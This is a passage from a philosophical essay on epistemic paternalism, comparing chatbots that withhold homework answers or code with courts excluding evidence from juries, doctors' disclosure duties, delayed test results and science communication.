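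A worked example also leaves the learner something to do. Even if the chatbot prints every line of the solution and the reason for each step, the pupil still has to understand why, if a product is zero, at least one of its factors must be zero. She can then try x² − 7x + 12 = 0 without help. She may instead skim the explanation and copy the last line. Experiments are needed to determine whether learners gain more from struggling first.

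With the invented numbers, withholding beats a bare answer by 1.85, but that doesn't show that it beats a good explanation. Suppose the chatbot gives the roots with a full explanation, which takes the pupil to 0.95 at once and adds some amount e on each of the ten later problems. Her total gain is then 0.65 + 10e, compared with 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5 for working it out herself. The two are equal when e is 0.185. If e is lower than that, a veritist should still prefer withholding. With e at 0.1, for example, withholding wins by 0.85.

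Recent philosophical work on AI and understanding mostly fits with this. Herman and Lara-Steidel (2025) argue that AI can help students develop understanding but can't give them understanding, or even the appearance of it, without effort on their part. The claim about appearance is hard to believe for homework, since a pupil can ask an AI for an explanation in her own style and hand it in.

Malfatti (2025), in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, notes that a sufficiently accurate chatbot could easily supply understanding if understanding only required knowing a correct explanation. She assumes that it also requires, among other things, a coherent set of beliefs for the explanation to fit into. A good teacher therefore has to work out how things look to the student. In her example, a student on a school trip sees flamingos at Lake Constance in November and supposes they escaped from a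 zoo. The teacher suggests climate change, and connects it to the warm air on the student's skin and the parrots they saw in the school courtyard last week.

Malfatti then told ChatGPT that she had seen the flamingos herself. It offered three possible causes: a migration gone off course, an escape, or a deliberate release. It never mentioned the climate. She judged that an average user would probably gain some understanding from this reply, though she didn't test any users. The teacher and the chatbot both simply answered. Malfatti does think that caring about students can require paternalism. Her example is a student who memorises facts only to win the pub quiz, whose teacher might set exams that nobody can pass without understanding the subject. This kind of paternalism doesn't require withholding answers, since the teacher can still answer every question the class asks.

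Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) worry that users will lose the habit of judging. Their paper, *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, uses "epistemia" for the feeling of knowing without the labour of judgement. A search engine gives users several documents to weigh, whereas a chatbot gives them one fluent answer. The paper's explanation relies on the contested view that language models continue patterns of text without forming beliefs about the world, but the worry about users need not depend on that view. To address the worry, a chatbot would have to show its sources or set two conflicting answers side by side, since asking the pupil which numbers multiply to 6 gives her no practice at judging a source.

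*Bullshit Universities*, a sceptical paper about AI in teaching, stresses that students need to "learn how" in order to "learn that", which supports having them do things for themselves. But it calls for universities to spend money on smaller classes and passionate teachers, and expresses little faith in chatbots as tutors of any sort.

### Naming the good

People lose some benefits of working out an answer once they are told it. Once someone has told the MIT student in Croce's example how mathematicians solved Hilbert's third problem, he can understand the proof, admire it and teach it, but he can no longer discover it for himself. If he waits and then gives up, he loses only time, because he can still read the proof. This seems the strongest reason for withholding in principle. It applies best when the problem is hard enough for the discovery to be meaningful and the person would care about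 having made it.

Before withholding an answer, a school or company should name the good it has in mind and say why the answer with a full explanation would not serve it. If the aim is for a pupil to know the roots, the answer would tell her. Wanting her to understand why the roots are 2 and 3 does not justify withholding it either, unless there is reason to think that she won't engage with an explanation or would learn less from it. A better reason is that she will be able to find a factorisation unaided, because watching someone else search for the right pair of numbers is different from searching for it herself. Even then, the chatbot could explain the first equation in full and withhold only the answer to the second.

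It is harder for the company to justify withholding code by telling the subscriber that he will understand his code better. If it gave him working code and explained it, he could run it, change a line and see what happened to the skid marks. That would help him understand the code at least as well as starting from an empty file. The company could say instead that it wants him to be able to write such code without an assistant, and an explanation might well not be enough for that, but he was paying for the assistant so that he wouldn't have to write the code himself.

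## How courts keep evidence from juries, and whether it works

When an American judge keeps a fact from jurors, she mainly wants them to decide correctly whether the defendant did it. The courtroom is simpler than the classroom because true belief is the main epistemic good at stake, and nobody expects a trial to make jurors better at weighing evidence. Goldman used the courtroom as the central example in his case for epistemic paternalism.

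### What the rules exclude

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern what juries may hear in United States federal courts, and many states have similar rules. Juries hear relevant evidence unless a rule or law excludes it. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Some exclusions have little to do with accuracy. For instance, a lawyer can't normally testify about what her client told her in confidence, because clients would otherwise stop confiding in lawyers. But four of the rules exist at least partly to keep jurors from making mistakes.

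Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if its "probative value is substantially outweighed" by certain dangers. Probative value is how much the evidence helps to settle a fact. The dangers include "unfair prejudice", confusing the issues and misleading the jury. Good prosecution evidence always hurts the defendant, so harm alone doesn't make it unfair. A gruesome photograph is unfairly prejudicial if it makes jurors want to punish somebody but doesn't help them decide who committed the crime. The word "substantially" means that judges admit the evidence in close cases.

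Rule 404 generally bars the prosecution from using a defendant's character or other crimes to show that he acted "in accordance with" that character on the occasion in question. The prosecution may use other crimes to prove something else, such as motive, plan or identity. If a man on trial for burglary broke into a different house ten years ago, the rule normally keeps that fact from the jury. But if both break-ins involved the same home-made key, the jury may hear about the earlier one, because it helps to show who committed the later one.

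*Rule 609* of the Federal Rules of Evidence can let a defendant's criminal record back in if he testifies. Lawyers may attack a witness's honesty by bringing up his past convictions. Miller (2014) explains that this is still an argument from character, but the lawyer is using it to suggest that the witness is lying, not that he committed the crime. Courts admit a testifying defendant's conviction for a serious crime only if its probative value "outweighs its prejudicial effect to that defendant". Other witnesses get only the weaker protection of Rule 403. Courts admit convictions for crimes of dishonesty, such as perjury, against defendants and other witnesses alike. The judge can then give a limiting instruction telling jurors to use the conviction only in deciding whether to believe the witness.

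The fourth rule excludes hearsay, which is a statement that someone made outside the present trial and that a lawyer offers as proof of what it states. Suppose Tom testifies that Anna told him she saw the defendant climb through the window. The defence can question Tom, but it needs to question Anna. The rule has many exceptions, and its limits keep changing. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court adopted an amendment, due to take effect on 1 December, about witnesses who contradict something they said earlier. The jury will be able to treat the earlier statement as proof as long as the witness testifies and the lawyers can cross-examine her about it. The old wording also required her to have made the statement under oath in a legal proceeding.

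### Goldman's argument

Philosophers commonly hold that a reasoner should base her beliefs on all the evidence she has. It seems to follow that she should also collect more evidence when doing so takes almost no effort or expense. In *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, Joshi (2025) quotes a parallel rule that Goldman considered. Under this rule, someone who controls the evidence another person will have when deciding a question should give her all the relevant evidence he can provide with negligible effort or expense. The rule concerns only what is best "from a purely epistemic point of view", so it sets aside privacy, kindness and the law.

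Judges break this rule whenever they withhold a defendant's criminal record from the jury. The record is relevant, because people with burglary convictions commit burglary more often than people without them, and telling the jury would take ten seconds. But if jurors are likely to give the record too much weight, hearing about it can make their judgment less accurate. Goldman concludes that someone who controls the evidence and cares only about truth should sometimes withhold relevant evidence. Pritchard quotes him as saying that the rules protect jurors from their own "folly", as parents might keep dangerous toys away from children.

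This is consistent with the principle about a person's own evidence, because jurors should still use everything they have legitimately heard. Goldman argues that someone who supplies evidence has to consider that the recipient may reason badly with it. If jurors always gave a past conviction its proper weight, accuracy would be no reason to hide it.

### When less evidence gets jurors closer

Suppose the other evidence makes it 50% likely that the defendant is guilty. His prior conviction should raise that to 60%, but jurors who give it too much weight will raise it to 80%. If the judge admits the conviction, their estimate will be 20 percentage points too high, whereas if she excludes it, their estimate will be 10 points too low. The jurors will therefore be more accurate if she excludes it, even though they will have less evidence.

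Now suppose the jurors overrate the conviction only a little and reach 67%. They are 7 points too high if they hear about it and 10 points too low if they don't, so the judge should let it in. Exclusion would help only if they went above 70%. Excluding evidence leaves jurors off by the full amount it should have moved them, so exclusion helps only if the evidence would have moved them more than twice that much. A judge who knows only that jurors overrate the evidence therefore doesn't know enough to exclude it.

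Jurors also have to deliver a verdict, and a more accurate belief doesn't always lead to a better verdict. Courts don't put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but suppose it means 90%. The table varies the strength of the other evidence while keeping the jurors' error the same. The prior conviction should multiply the odds of guilt by 1.5, turning 1 to 1 into 3 to 2, but the jurors multiply them by 4, which gives 4 to 1.

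| Other evidence alone (conviction excluded) | Proper figure with the conviction | Jurors' figure if they hear it | Effect of excluding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 80% | More accurate belief, same verdict: not guilty |
| 80% | 86% | 94% | More accurate belief, prevents an unwarranted conviction |
| 88% | 92% | 97% | More accurate belief, prevents a warranted conviction |

In the last row, excluding the conviction leaves the jurors' estimate about 4 points too low, while hearing it would have left the estimate 5 points too high. Exclusion brings them slightly closer to the right figure but leads them to the wrong verdict. This may be acceptable in a legal system that treats convicting the innocent as far worse than acquitting the guilty, but that is a moral reason, and Goldman meant his argument to work without one.

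So a judge needs to know roughly how strong the other evidence is, how much the conviction should add, and how much jurors will think it adds. She also needs to know what they will assume if they hear nothing about it. Macleod (2023) calls this a blind spot of evidence law, because jurors may fill the gap with their own biases. As evidence that this happens, he reports preregistered experiments with 1,131 participants in which he varied the defendant's race.

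Gap-filling changes the calculation. Suppose jurors who hear nothing about a record think there is a 50% chance that the defendant has one, and would overrate it as before. Their estimate is then 65%, halfway between 50% and 80%. This is only 5 points too high for a defendant with a record, so hiding it has still helped. But the estimate is also 65% for a defendant without a record, when it should be 50% or a little less. Hiding other defendants' records therefore leaves him worse off, unless his lawyer finds a way to tell the jury that he has none.

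### What mock jurors do with a criminal record

The first study of how prior convictions affect verdicts, by Kalven and Zeisel in 1966, looked at real cases. According to Cowley and Colyer's *Asymmetries in Prior Conviction Reasoning* (2010), it found that juries returned guilty verdicts about 27% more often when there was a prior conviction, especially when the other evidence was ambiguous. But real defendants with records may differ from other defendants in many ways, such as being more likely to be guilty or less willing to testify. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving mock jurors the same trial and changing only the record.

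Wissler and Saks (1985), in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, tested such instructions using two criminal cases and four versions of the defendant's record. By law, jurors may use a previous conviction to judge whether a defendant is telling the truth, but not as a sign that he committed the crime. The participants did roughly the reverse. The record made no difference to how credible they found the defendant, whom they rated the least credible witness whatever his record. But it did affect how often they convicted him, which was most often when the earlier crime was the same as the current charge.

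When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, such as a remark that a witness blurts out, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts in the direction it favored, and instructions to ignore it did not effectively eliminate the effect. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible, although a 1995 experiment by Kerri Pickel is subtitled *A Legal Explanation Does Not Help*.

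More recently, researchers have looked for better remedies. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* tests several that draw on cognitive and social psychology. It starts from the finding that jurors who hear inadmissible evidence convict more often, even when the admissible evidence is the same. It also notes that appeals courts still treat the standard instruction as a sufficient safeguard.

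Other experiments suggest that jurors handle such evidence better. In *Mock Jury and Juror Responses to Uncharged Acts of Sexual Misconduct*, evidence that the accused had done similar things before made participants think him more likely to be guilty. But the researchers found no sign in the juries' deliberations that it led to forbidden reasoning or a lower standard of proof, and concluded that there was little danger of unfair prejudice. *This Is Your Sword* describes a civil trial staged to be as realistic as possible, with a video that experienced lawyers had checked and participants from two actual jury pools. A witness's past conviction for dishonesty made no significant difference to the outcome. The prejudice that experiments find from prior convictions may therefore depend largely on the kind of case and on how closely the experiment resembles a trial.

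A more basic problem with using any of these studies to support Goldman is that a rise in convictions doesn't show that jurors overrated the evidence. Good reasoning would produce some increase, as in the invented example, where jurors should move from 50% to 60%. To show overrating, an experimenter needs an independent figure for how much the earlier conviction is worth as evidence, and a made-up trial has no true answer to check against. Even the result for matching crimes is ambiguous, because someone with two burglary convictions is probably more likely to be guilty of a new burglary charge than someone with a perjury conviction, although the law doesn't let jurors reason that way.

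Experiments give good evidence that jurors often fail to use information only in the way a judge tells them to. If a court has decided that jurors would be better off without a fact, it should therefore try to keep them from hearing it in the first place. It is harder to establish whether they would be better off without it. Courts exclude some evidence because it misleads and some because the police broke the law to get it. A juror who can't disregard an illegally recorded confession is disobeying the judge, but she may also be right about who committed the crime.

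### The case for letting everything in

Jeremy Bentham thought that the English courts of his day excluded far too much evidence. *Less Evidence, Better Knowledge* (Ehrenberg, 2015) sets out his argument, which has influenced lawyers for two centuries. In ordinary life, people learn things by considering everything relevant and giving each piece the weight it deserves, discounting unreliable evidence after they have looked at it. Exclusionary rules settle part of this weighing in advance, before anyone knows the details of the case. If jurors are prejudiced, the courts could choose and train them more carefully.

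Bentham saw a problem with hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement. He recommended excluding it when that person could come to court, but admitting it when questioning them was impossible or would cause too much delay, trouble or expense. Ehrenberg says this exception is so wide that it leaves little of the rule. Bentham reasoned that a wrong decision based on missing information does more harm than one based on imperfect information. If the imperfect information later turns out to be false, a retrial can correct the decision.

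The philosopher Larry Laudan similarly argued in *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006) that many exclusions make it harder to find out what happened, and that courts serving the truth should let juries hear far more of the relevant evidence. Brian Leiter and Ronald Allen were closer to Goldman in *Naturalized Epistemology and the Law of Evidence* (2001). They accepted truth as a proper test for the rules, but insisted that whether a rule passes is an empirical question about how actual jurors reason under actual conditions. This seems right, and it means that Goldman's argument shows that hiding evidence *can* help, but not that Rule 404 or the hearsay rule does. Todd Pettys, a law professor whom Ehrenberg cites, objects instead that excluding evidence can violate jurors' autonomy.

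One reply to Bentham is that admitting all evidence can reduce what the jury hears. A defendant can keep many of his convictions out under Rule 609 by not testifying. Bellin (2024), in *Eliminating Rule 609*, argues that this silence is one of the rule's main effects and deprives jurors of a witness whose account may matter a great deal. He wants to abolish the rule, partly because its balancing test has produced inconsistent and mistaken decisions. A jury that never learned about an old burglary might then hear the defendant's own account of where he was on the night of the alleged crime, and be better informed overall.

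Ehrenberg's defence of exclusion is more unusual, because it would apply even to ideal jurors. It relies on epistemic contextualism, the view that how much justification a person needs to count as knowing something varies with the context. If a neighbour mentions that the bakery opens on Sundays, you know it well enough to walk there for bread, but you might not know it well enough to order a wedding cake for collection that day. People usually believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, and society could hardly function otherwise. Ehrenberg argues that hearsay invites jurors to assess information in this everyday way, and so pulls the trial towards everyday standards. A criminal court needs a higher standard, applied equally to every defendant, so it should exclude even some reliable hearsay.

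This would also explain why judges should follow the rules when they decide cases without a jury, though many think themselves able to weigh everything properly. Ehrenberg says that his argument doesn't depend on psychological findings about how well people handle evidence, so the mock-jury studies can't easily refute it. But it is hard to see why jurors couldn't hear a reliable piece of hearsay and hold it to a demanding standard, at least if the judge reminded them to. His proposal could also be expensive in individual cases. If Anna is dead, and Tom's report of what she said would clear the defendant, a uniform standard of knowledge is poor compensation for leaving it out. (The actual rules have exceptions for some statements by people who can't testify.)

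### Is a guided mode like a rule of evidence?

Goldman's legal argument doesn't help the pupil's school, though a company might cite the courts as a precedent for a chatbot that withholds answers, since judges may hide relevant facts from competent adults to improve their judgement. A court hides a conviction because jurors will probably give it too much weight, but the pupil can't give too much weight to the correct roots of her equation.

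A coding assistant could do something much closer to what courts do. Suppose the subscriber asks why his skid marks don't fade, and the assistant has a hunch that is 60% likely to be right. If programmers tend to treat such hunches as 80% likely and stop looking for other causes, the assistant might do better to run more tests before mentioning it. It would be withholding the hunch to protect a true belief. The committee of judges and lawyers who advise on the Federal Rules of Evidence has been considering similar protection for juries. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a draft Rule 707 that would exclude some AI output unless the party offering it could show that it was reliable, ordinarily by calling an expert. The committee decided in May 2026 to study the draft further. For the coding assistant, though, telling the subscriber that the hunch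 is only 60% likely may work better than withholding it.

The two cases also differ in whose interests are at stake. Pritchard notes, as Goldman did, that the rules of evidence mainly benefit defendants, not jurors. He still counts the rules as epistemic paternalism because they share enough features with the standard cases, although they look like the indirect kind, which strictly fails Jackson's definition. The rules are easier to justify because they protect someone other than the juror. She is deciding whether another person goes to prison, and she has no general right to do that however she likes. The subscriber who misjudges his own racing game doesn't put anyone at that risk, so the company has a weaker reason to interfere than the judge.

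Courts also limit the judge's power to withhold evidence. The rules are public, and the lawyers on both sides usually know what the judge has excluded and can argue about it before and after the ruling. A pupil whose AI withholds an answer has nobody in the conversation to argue that she has already tried and should now see it. OpenAI can revise its study mode's instructions quickly, whereas the judges' advisory committee spent years on a small change to Rule 609. The change would admit a testifying defendant's past conviction for a crime not involving dishonesty only if its value "substantially" outweighed the prejudice. The committee received fifteen public comments, all but one strongly in favour, and voted 7 to 2 for the change. The body above it, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), approved the change unanimously. Bantz (2026) reported in October, in *New Rule On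 Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*, that the executive arm of the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, had then intervened and the Justice Department had withdrawn its support.

That is far too slow for software, and these safeguards don't always work. The advisory committee proposed the change because many courts had been misapplying the existing test and admitting inflammatory convictions. Appeals rarely corrected these mistakes, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that a defendant can appeal a decision to admit a conviction only if he testifies. He loses that right if he stays silent for fear of the conviction. AI companies might learn from this that a right to complain is worth little if people lose it by reacting naturally to the decision. For example, a pupil who gives up on the guided mode and copies a friend's homework will probably never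 complain about the mode.

A trial also has a fixed question and an end. The judge can consider how evidence of a past conviction will affect this verdict without worrying much about what the jurors will believe next year. A chatbot's user asks questions on many subjects, and his beliefs about one subject affect his beliefs about others. Joshi argues that these "epistemic spillovers" are a serious problem for epistemic paternalism, because hiding or adding evidence in one area can distort someone's reasoning elsewhere. He thinks that anyone who interferes would have to be in an exceptionally strong epistemic position, and that this is rarely achievable in practice. A pupil whose chatbot withholds algebra answers may conclude that it is also hiding something when she asks about the news.

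AI companies can test the effects of withholding information in ways that courts can't. A judge usually never learns whether an excluded conviction would have misled the jury, and often nobody learns for certain whether the defendant was guilty. A company can give the guided mode to half of a group of willing pupils and ordinary answers to the rest, then set them all the same quadratics a month later without the chatbot. Because each equation has a known answer, the company can compare how many each group gets right.

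## Curated disclosure in teaching, medicine and science communication

Anyone who explains something leaves things out. Curated disclosure means choosing what to tell someone, in what order and how simplified, for her benefit, and most of it isn't paternalism. In *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, Joshi argues that summarising a study and highlighting its main results doesn't interfere with anyone's inquiry, because readers can still collect and weigh information as they like. Leaving out a finding because it might lead readers to the wrong conclusion is different, and Joshi is unsure about a finding that appears only in footnote 38.

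### Teaching a theory that isn't quite true

Teachers have to select what to teach and when, because a course has a fixed number of hours, later topics build on earlier ones, and pupils can't choose between topics they have never heard of. A class taught everything about quadratics in the first lesson would probably remember little of it.

Simplified theories are the harder case. Schools teach Newtonian mechanics years before relativity or quantum mechanics, and for everyday purposes it is extremely accurate. If a passenger walks forward at 2 metres per second on a train moving at 30 metres per second, Newtonian mechanics adds the two speeds, so she passes the platform at 32. Relativity gives a figure lower by less than a trillionth of a metre per second. But if a spacecraft leaves Earth at 60% of the speed of light and fires a probe forward at 60% relative to itself, adding the speeds gives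 the probe 120% of the speed of light, while relativity gives about 88%.

A teacher teaching Newton's laws can leave out relativity and quantum mechanics, or add that the laws work for things much bigger than atoms and much slower than light, without telling the class anything false. In Bullock's example, the teacher instead says that Newtonian mechanics is the complete account of motion.

The same choice comes up with quadratics. No ordinary number solves x² − 5x + 7 = 0, but it has solutions in the complex numbers, which pupils may meet a few years later. If the teacher moves on to another equation, the pupil has a gap in her knowledge that she may notice and ask about. If the teacher tells her that the equation has no solutions, she has no reason to ask, and she may wrongly conclude that anyone who writes √−3 has made a mistake.

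Qualifications sometimes confuse beginners, as defenders of false simplifications can point out, but telling pupils that an equation has "no solutions among the numbers you know" is true and hardly more confusing than telling them it has no solutions. Defenders can also say that a later course will correct the error, but it will do so only for the pupils who take it. Someone who gives up physics at 16 may believe for life that Newton's account is complete.

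### What doctors may keep from patients

The Hippocratic writings advised physicians to reveal nothing about a patient's condition, because many patients had got worse after being told. According to Moore (2018), a survey published in 1961 suggested that 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves, and others felt that treatment was futile. This is ordinary paternalism, since the doctor wants to protect the patient's health and doesn't expect her to know more as a result.

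British law long let the medical profession decide much of what doctors should tell patients. Under the Bolam test, a doctor was not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted. The UK Supreme Court dropped that test for advice about risks in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, gave birth in 1999. She faced a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her doctor had a policy of not mentioning this risk, because women who heard about it would ask for caesareans, which she thought were against their interests. Complications followed, and the baby was born with serious disabilities.

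The judges reasoned that it takes medical skill to work out the risks of a birth, but not to decide whether the mother should hear about them. The choice is hers, and she may base it on things that aren't medical. A doctor must therefore take reasonable care to tell patients about "material" risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. A small risk of blindness in one eye, for example, matters more to someone who is already blind in the other.

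The judges kept a "therapeutic exception". A doctor may withhold a risk if she reasonably believes that disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not to stop the patient from making a choice that the doctor considers unwise. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, interprets this narrowly in *Decision making and consent*. Under this guidance, becoming upset, refusing treatment or choosing an alternative doesn't count as serious harm, and a relative's request isn't a good enough reason to withhold information. Doctors who are considering withholding information should take legal advice. A doctor who only delays information must tell the patient there is more to discuss, and must record what she hasn't shared, why, and when she can share it.

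Patients can also choose not to know the risks of a treatment. The judges in *Montgomery* compared this to ignoring the leaflet in a packet of medicine, and said that a doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who makes clear she would rather not. Medical Protection's *Should you mention death when the risk is small* advises doctors to ask why, then respect the patient's wishes while still telling her enough to give valid consent. A doctor who follows this advice isn't being paternalistic, though one who insists on telling her everything might be, as with Bullock's unwilling patient.

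Full disclosure may not remove a doctor's influence over a patient's decision, because the doctor still has to present the information in some order. If she ends with the risks, the patient may think mainly about them and be less willing to accept the treatment than if she had ended with the benefits. The General Medical Council (GMC) tells doctors to be aware of how their own preferences might affect their advice and the language they use.

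### Three days before a cancer result

American states have been arguing about whether patients should read a bad test result before or after they talk to a doctor. Since April 2021, a federal rule has required healthcare providers to make nearly all results available online as soon as patients ask for them. Texas made an exception from 1 September 2025 for results that may show cancer or a genetic marker. These can't appear online until the third day after they are final, though a doctor may phone sooner. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis S.B. 922* records the sponsor's reasons, which were that patients who learn such news from a screen suffer more stress and sometimes misunderstand the results. Because the second reason concerns patients' understanding, it brings the law closer to epistemic paternalism than the Hippocratic advice was.

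It isn't obvious that patients want this protection. In *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, a survey of 8,139 people at four American medical centres, 96% preferred to see results immediately, even if their practitioner had not yet reviewed them. But Robeznieks, in *States move to give patients more control over test results*, cites a survey by the American Medical Association (AMA) in which 65% of 1,000 patients wanted to speak to their doctor before getting life-changing results. The AMA's survey calls for some caution because the AMA campaigns for a pause. The AMA also asked specifically about life-changing results, and people may well want to see their cholesterol figures at once but hear about a cancer diagnosis from a doctor.

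A Dutch hospital let patients choose how long to wait before their test results appeared online. Hulter, Langendoen and colleagues (2023) examined the choices of 4,592 patients in *Patients' choices regarding online access to laboratory, radiology and pathology test results*. For blood and urine tests, 77% chose one day, the shortest delay available, and 20% chose seven. For scans and tissue samples, 95% chose seven days. That was the shortest delay available for these tests, so the data don't show whether patients would have liked the results sooner, but few chose a longer wait. In both groups, fewer than 1% chose never to see their results.

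The AMA's model law would let any patient who asks have her results without delay. A Colorado bill began with a similar exception, but senators removed it and left the decision to the provider, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Sensitive Test Results in Health Care* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 29 to 5, and a House committee then shelved it, according to FastDemocracy's *Sensitive Test Results in Health Care* (2026). Federal regulators withdrew a proposed exception that would have protected radiologists who delay a result at the patient's request. Radiologists now have no clear federal protection when they do this, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Information blocking rules update*. Patients outside Texas may therefore have trouble getting a delay they ask for, even though Texans get one without asking.

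### John's case against openness

Doctors usually know whom they are talking to, while climate scientists who address the public are talking to millions of strangers, some of whom distrust them. In his 2018 paper *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John denied that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent with the public.

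Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out two premises that non-experts need in order to learn from an institution such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The first is that the best explanation for the institution making a claim is that the claim meets scientific standards. The second is that they should accept claims that meet those standards. Climate sceptics usually reject the first premise because they think that money or politics explains what the IPCC reports. People who dismiss astrology reject the equivalent of the second, since they may grant that astrologers follow their own standards but see no reason to believe the results.

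Neither premise is about what any individual scientist believes. John infers that a spokeswoman can properly announce her panel's consensus even if she privately disagrees with it, and that she shouldn't announce a private hunch that nobody has reviewed.

He argues against transparency on the grounds that many people have a false picture of science. They may think, for instance, that good scientists never cling to a theory, although a new theory often needs stubborn supporters until enough evidence comes in. If these people see how scientists really work, they may stop trusting scientists who deserve their trust. Transparency might give them a better picture in the long run, but it could do great harm in the short term.

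Honesty about uncertainty can also backfire. In a hypothetical case where the evidence supports warming of 2 to 4 degrees, a listener who hears the range may decide that scientists don't know what they are talking about, while one who hears "3 degrees" may correctly come to believe that serious warming is coming. John grants that honesty should be the default, but thinks institutions should aim for claims that people will accept and benefit epistemically from believing.

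John doesn't think scientists may say whatever gets the result they want. He would forbid "wishful speaking", which *An ethical obligation to ignore the unreliable* (2019) describes as endorsing unreliable conclusions for the effects of people believing them. The main example in *Scientific deceit* (John 2018) is "ghost-managed" drug research, which a company directs from behind the scenes. On this view, a climate scientist could leave the error bars off a well-supported claim, but a drug company couldn't promote a badly supported one.

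The argument about sincerity seems right and gives little cause for concern, because a spokeswoman who reports her panel's consensus is telling the truth about it. The other two arguments are more doubtful. Figdor points out that scientific institutions compete for belief with companies, campaigners and news channels, so listeners need a further premise, that they should give science priority over its rivals. She argues that honesty and transparency matter most to institutions that no longer get this priority automatically, which is the situation that worries John. Moore compares John's proposal to the way doctors hid cancer diagnoses, because in both cases experts distrust lay people. Kelsall also rejects John's position in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*.

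*Lying increases trust in science* gives some support to John's fear about trust, arguing that openness about good news raises public trust and openness about bad news lowers it. The paper treats this as a problem to solve by teaching people that science is fallible, not as permission to lie. But *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026), an article on the ethics site Impact Ethics, argues that trust erodes when people suspect someone of withholding information "for their own good". The article offers this as an observation, without measurements. The two claims are compatible, because concealment may preserve trust until somebody notices it.

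Suppose that admitting an uncertainty lowers trust by 5 points, and that hiding it lowers trust by 30 points, but only if people find out. Hiding it then preserves more trust on average only if the chance of discovery is below one in six (5/30). An organisation with hundreds of contributors and determined opponents can't count on the chance being that low.

It is also unclear how much of this is epistemic paternalism. A scientist who hides uncertainty mainly so that voters will support a carbon tax has a political motive and would have to defend the deception on political grounds.

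### How hidden evidence spills over

Joshi leaves trust and autonomy mostly aside and asks whether controlling evidence is likely to leave people better informed. His argument runs as follows:

1. What a piece of evidence supports depends on what else a person knows.
2. Someone who hides evidence to protect one belief also removes it from every other question it bears on.
3. People are generally good at seeing what new evidence means, so they will usually judge those other questions worse without it.
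4. To avoid this, the person hiding the evidence must understand the other subjects too, and must know roughly what the hearer already knows.
5. Experts know narrow fields, and people are often wrong about what others think. Joshi cites research in which American partisans overestimated how extreme their opponents were, and the people most active in persuading others were more likely to misjudge them.
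6. So hiding evidence is hard to justify outside small, self-contained subjects.

His example is a murder mystery. Wadsworth killed Green, and Mustard wants Peacock to believe it. He tells her about Wadsworth's fingerprints, lack of an alibi and motive (Green had discovered Wadsworth's insurance fraud). Mustard knows that Green's former wife, Scarlett, left the mansion that evening, but he doesn't tell Peacock because she already makes too much of their bitter divorce. Peacock comes to believe, correctly, that Wadsworth did it.

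But unlike Mustard, Peacock knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts to pay off soon. If Peacock had heard that Scarlett was at the mansion, she would have worked out that Scarlett was in on the fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hearing this would have lowered her confidence in Wadsworth's guilt from 0.9 to 0.6 but raised her confidence in Scarlett's part in the fraud from 0.2 to 0.8. Both claims are true, so Mustard's silence leaves Peacock's confidence 0.3 higher in the first and 0.6 lower in the second than if he had told her. He can't see the loss because he doesn't know about Scarlett's job or debts.

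Spillovers could also be good, if the hidden evidence would have misled Peacock about something else. Joshi's third step is meant to show that good spillovers are less likely than bad ones. He also argues that if Peacock stays silent about Scarlett and the police convict an innocent person as a result, Mustard is partly responsible, and the good he did elsewhere doesn't cancel that. Joshi would prefer Mustard to tell Peacock about Scarlett and explain that he has already taken it into account.

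Hardly anything else a pupil believes depends on whether the roots of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 are 2 and 3, and Joshi himself accepts that a mathematics teacher may interfere to help pupils understand long division. But the pupil can also use the answer to check her method. Suppose she factorises correctly and then writes −2 and −3 as the roots, copying the signs from the brackets. The right answer would show her the mistake. If the chatbot withholds it and doesn't tell her that hers is wrong, she may make the same mistake in the next ten equations. The chatbot can avoid this spillover just by marking her attempt.

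The subscriber's code has more connections. Reading a finished function that fades skid marks might show him that his game slows down after ten minutes because it never deletes old marks. The assistant can't know that he would have noticed this, especially if he has never mentioned the slowdown.

### What the accepted practices share

People mostly accept curated disclosure when it covers a limited subject, when the person doing it knows the audience, and when the listener will get the rest later or can ask for it. A good algebra course meets all three conditions. So does a doctor who tells a frightened patient that there is more to discuss and books a time for it. John's proposal meets none of them well, because climate claims bear on economics and politics, the audience is everyone, and nobody has planned a later correction.

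When access is on request, the patients who know least about the risks are least able to ask about them. The judges in *Montgomery* noticed this problem in the older law, which made some of a doctor's duties depend on the patient's questions. It also arises with hidden risks and false simplifications in general, but not with a withheld homework answer, because the pupil knows that her equation has an answer and has already asked for it.

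Her school's lock meets the other conditions less well if it applies to every conversation, not only those about mathematics. Her teacher may know that she has understood quadratics since last year, but the chatbot has only what she has typed to go on. The company behind the coding assistant knows even less about its audience if it gives the same lesson to a beginner and a senior developer.

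## When interference without consent could be justified

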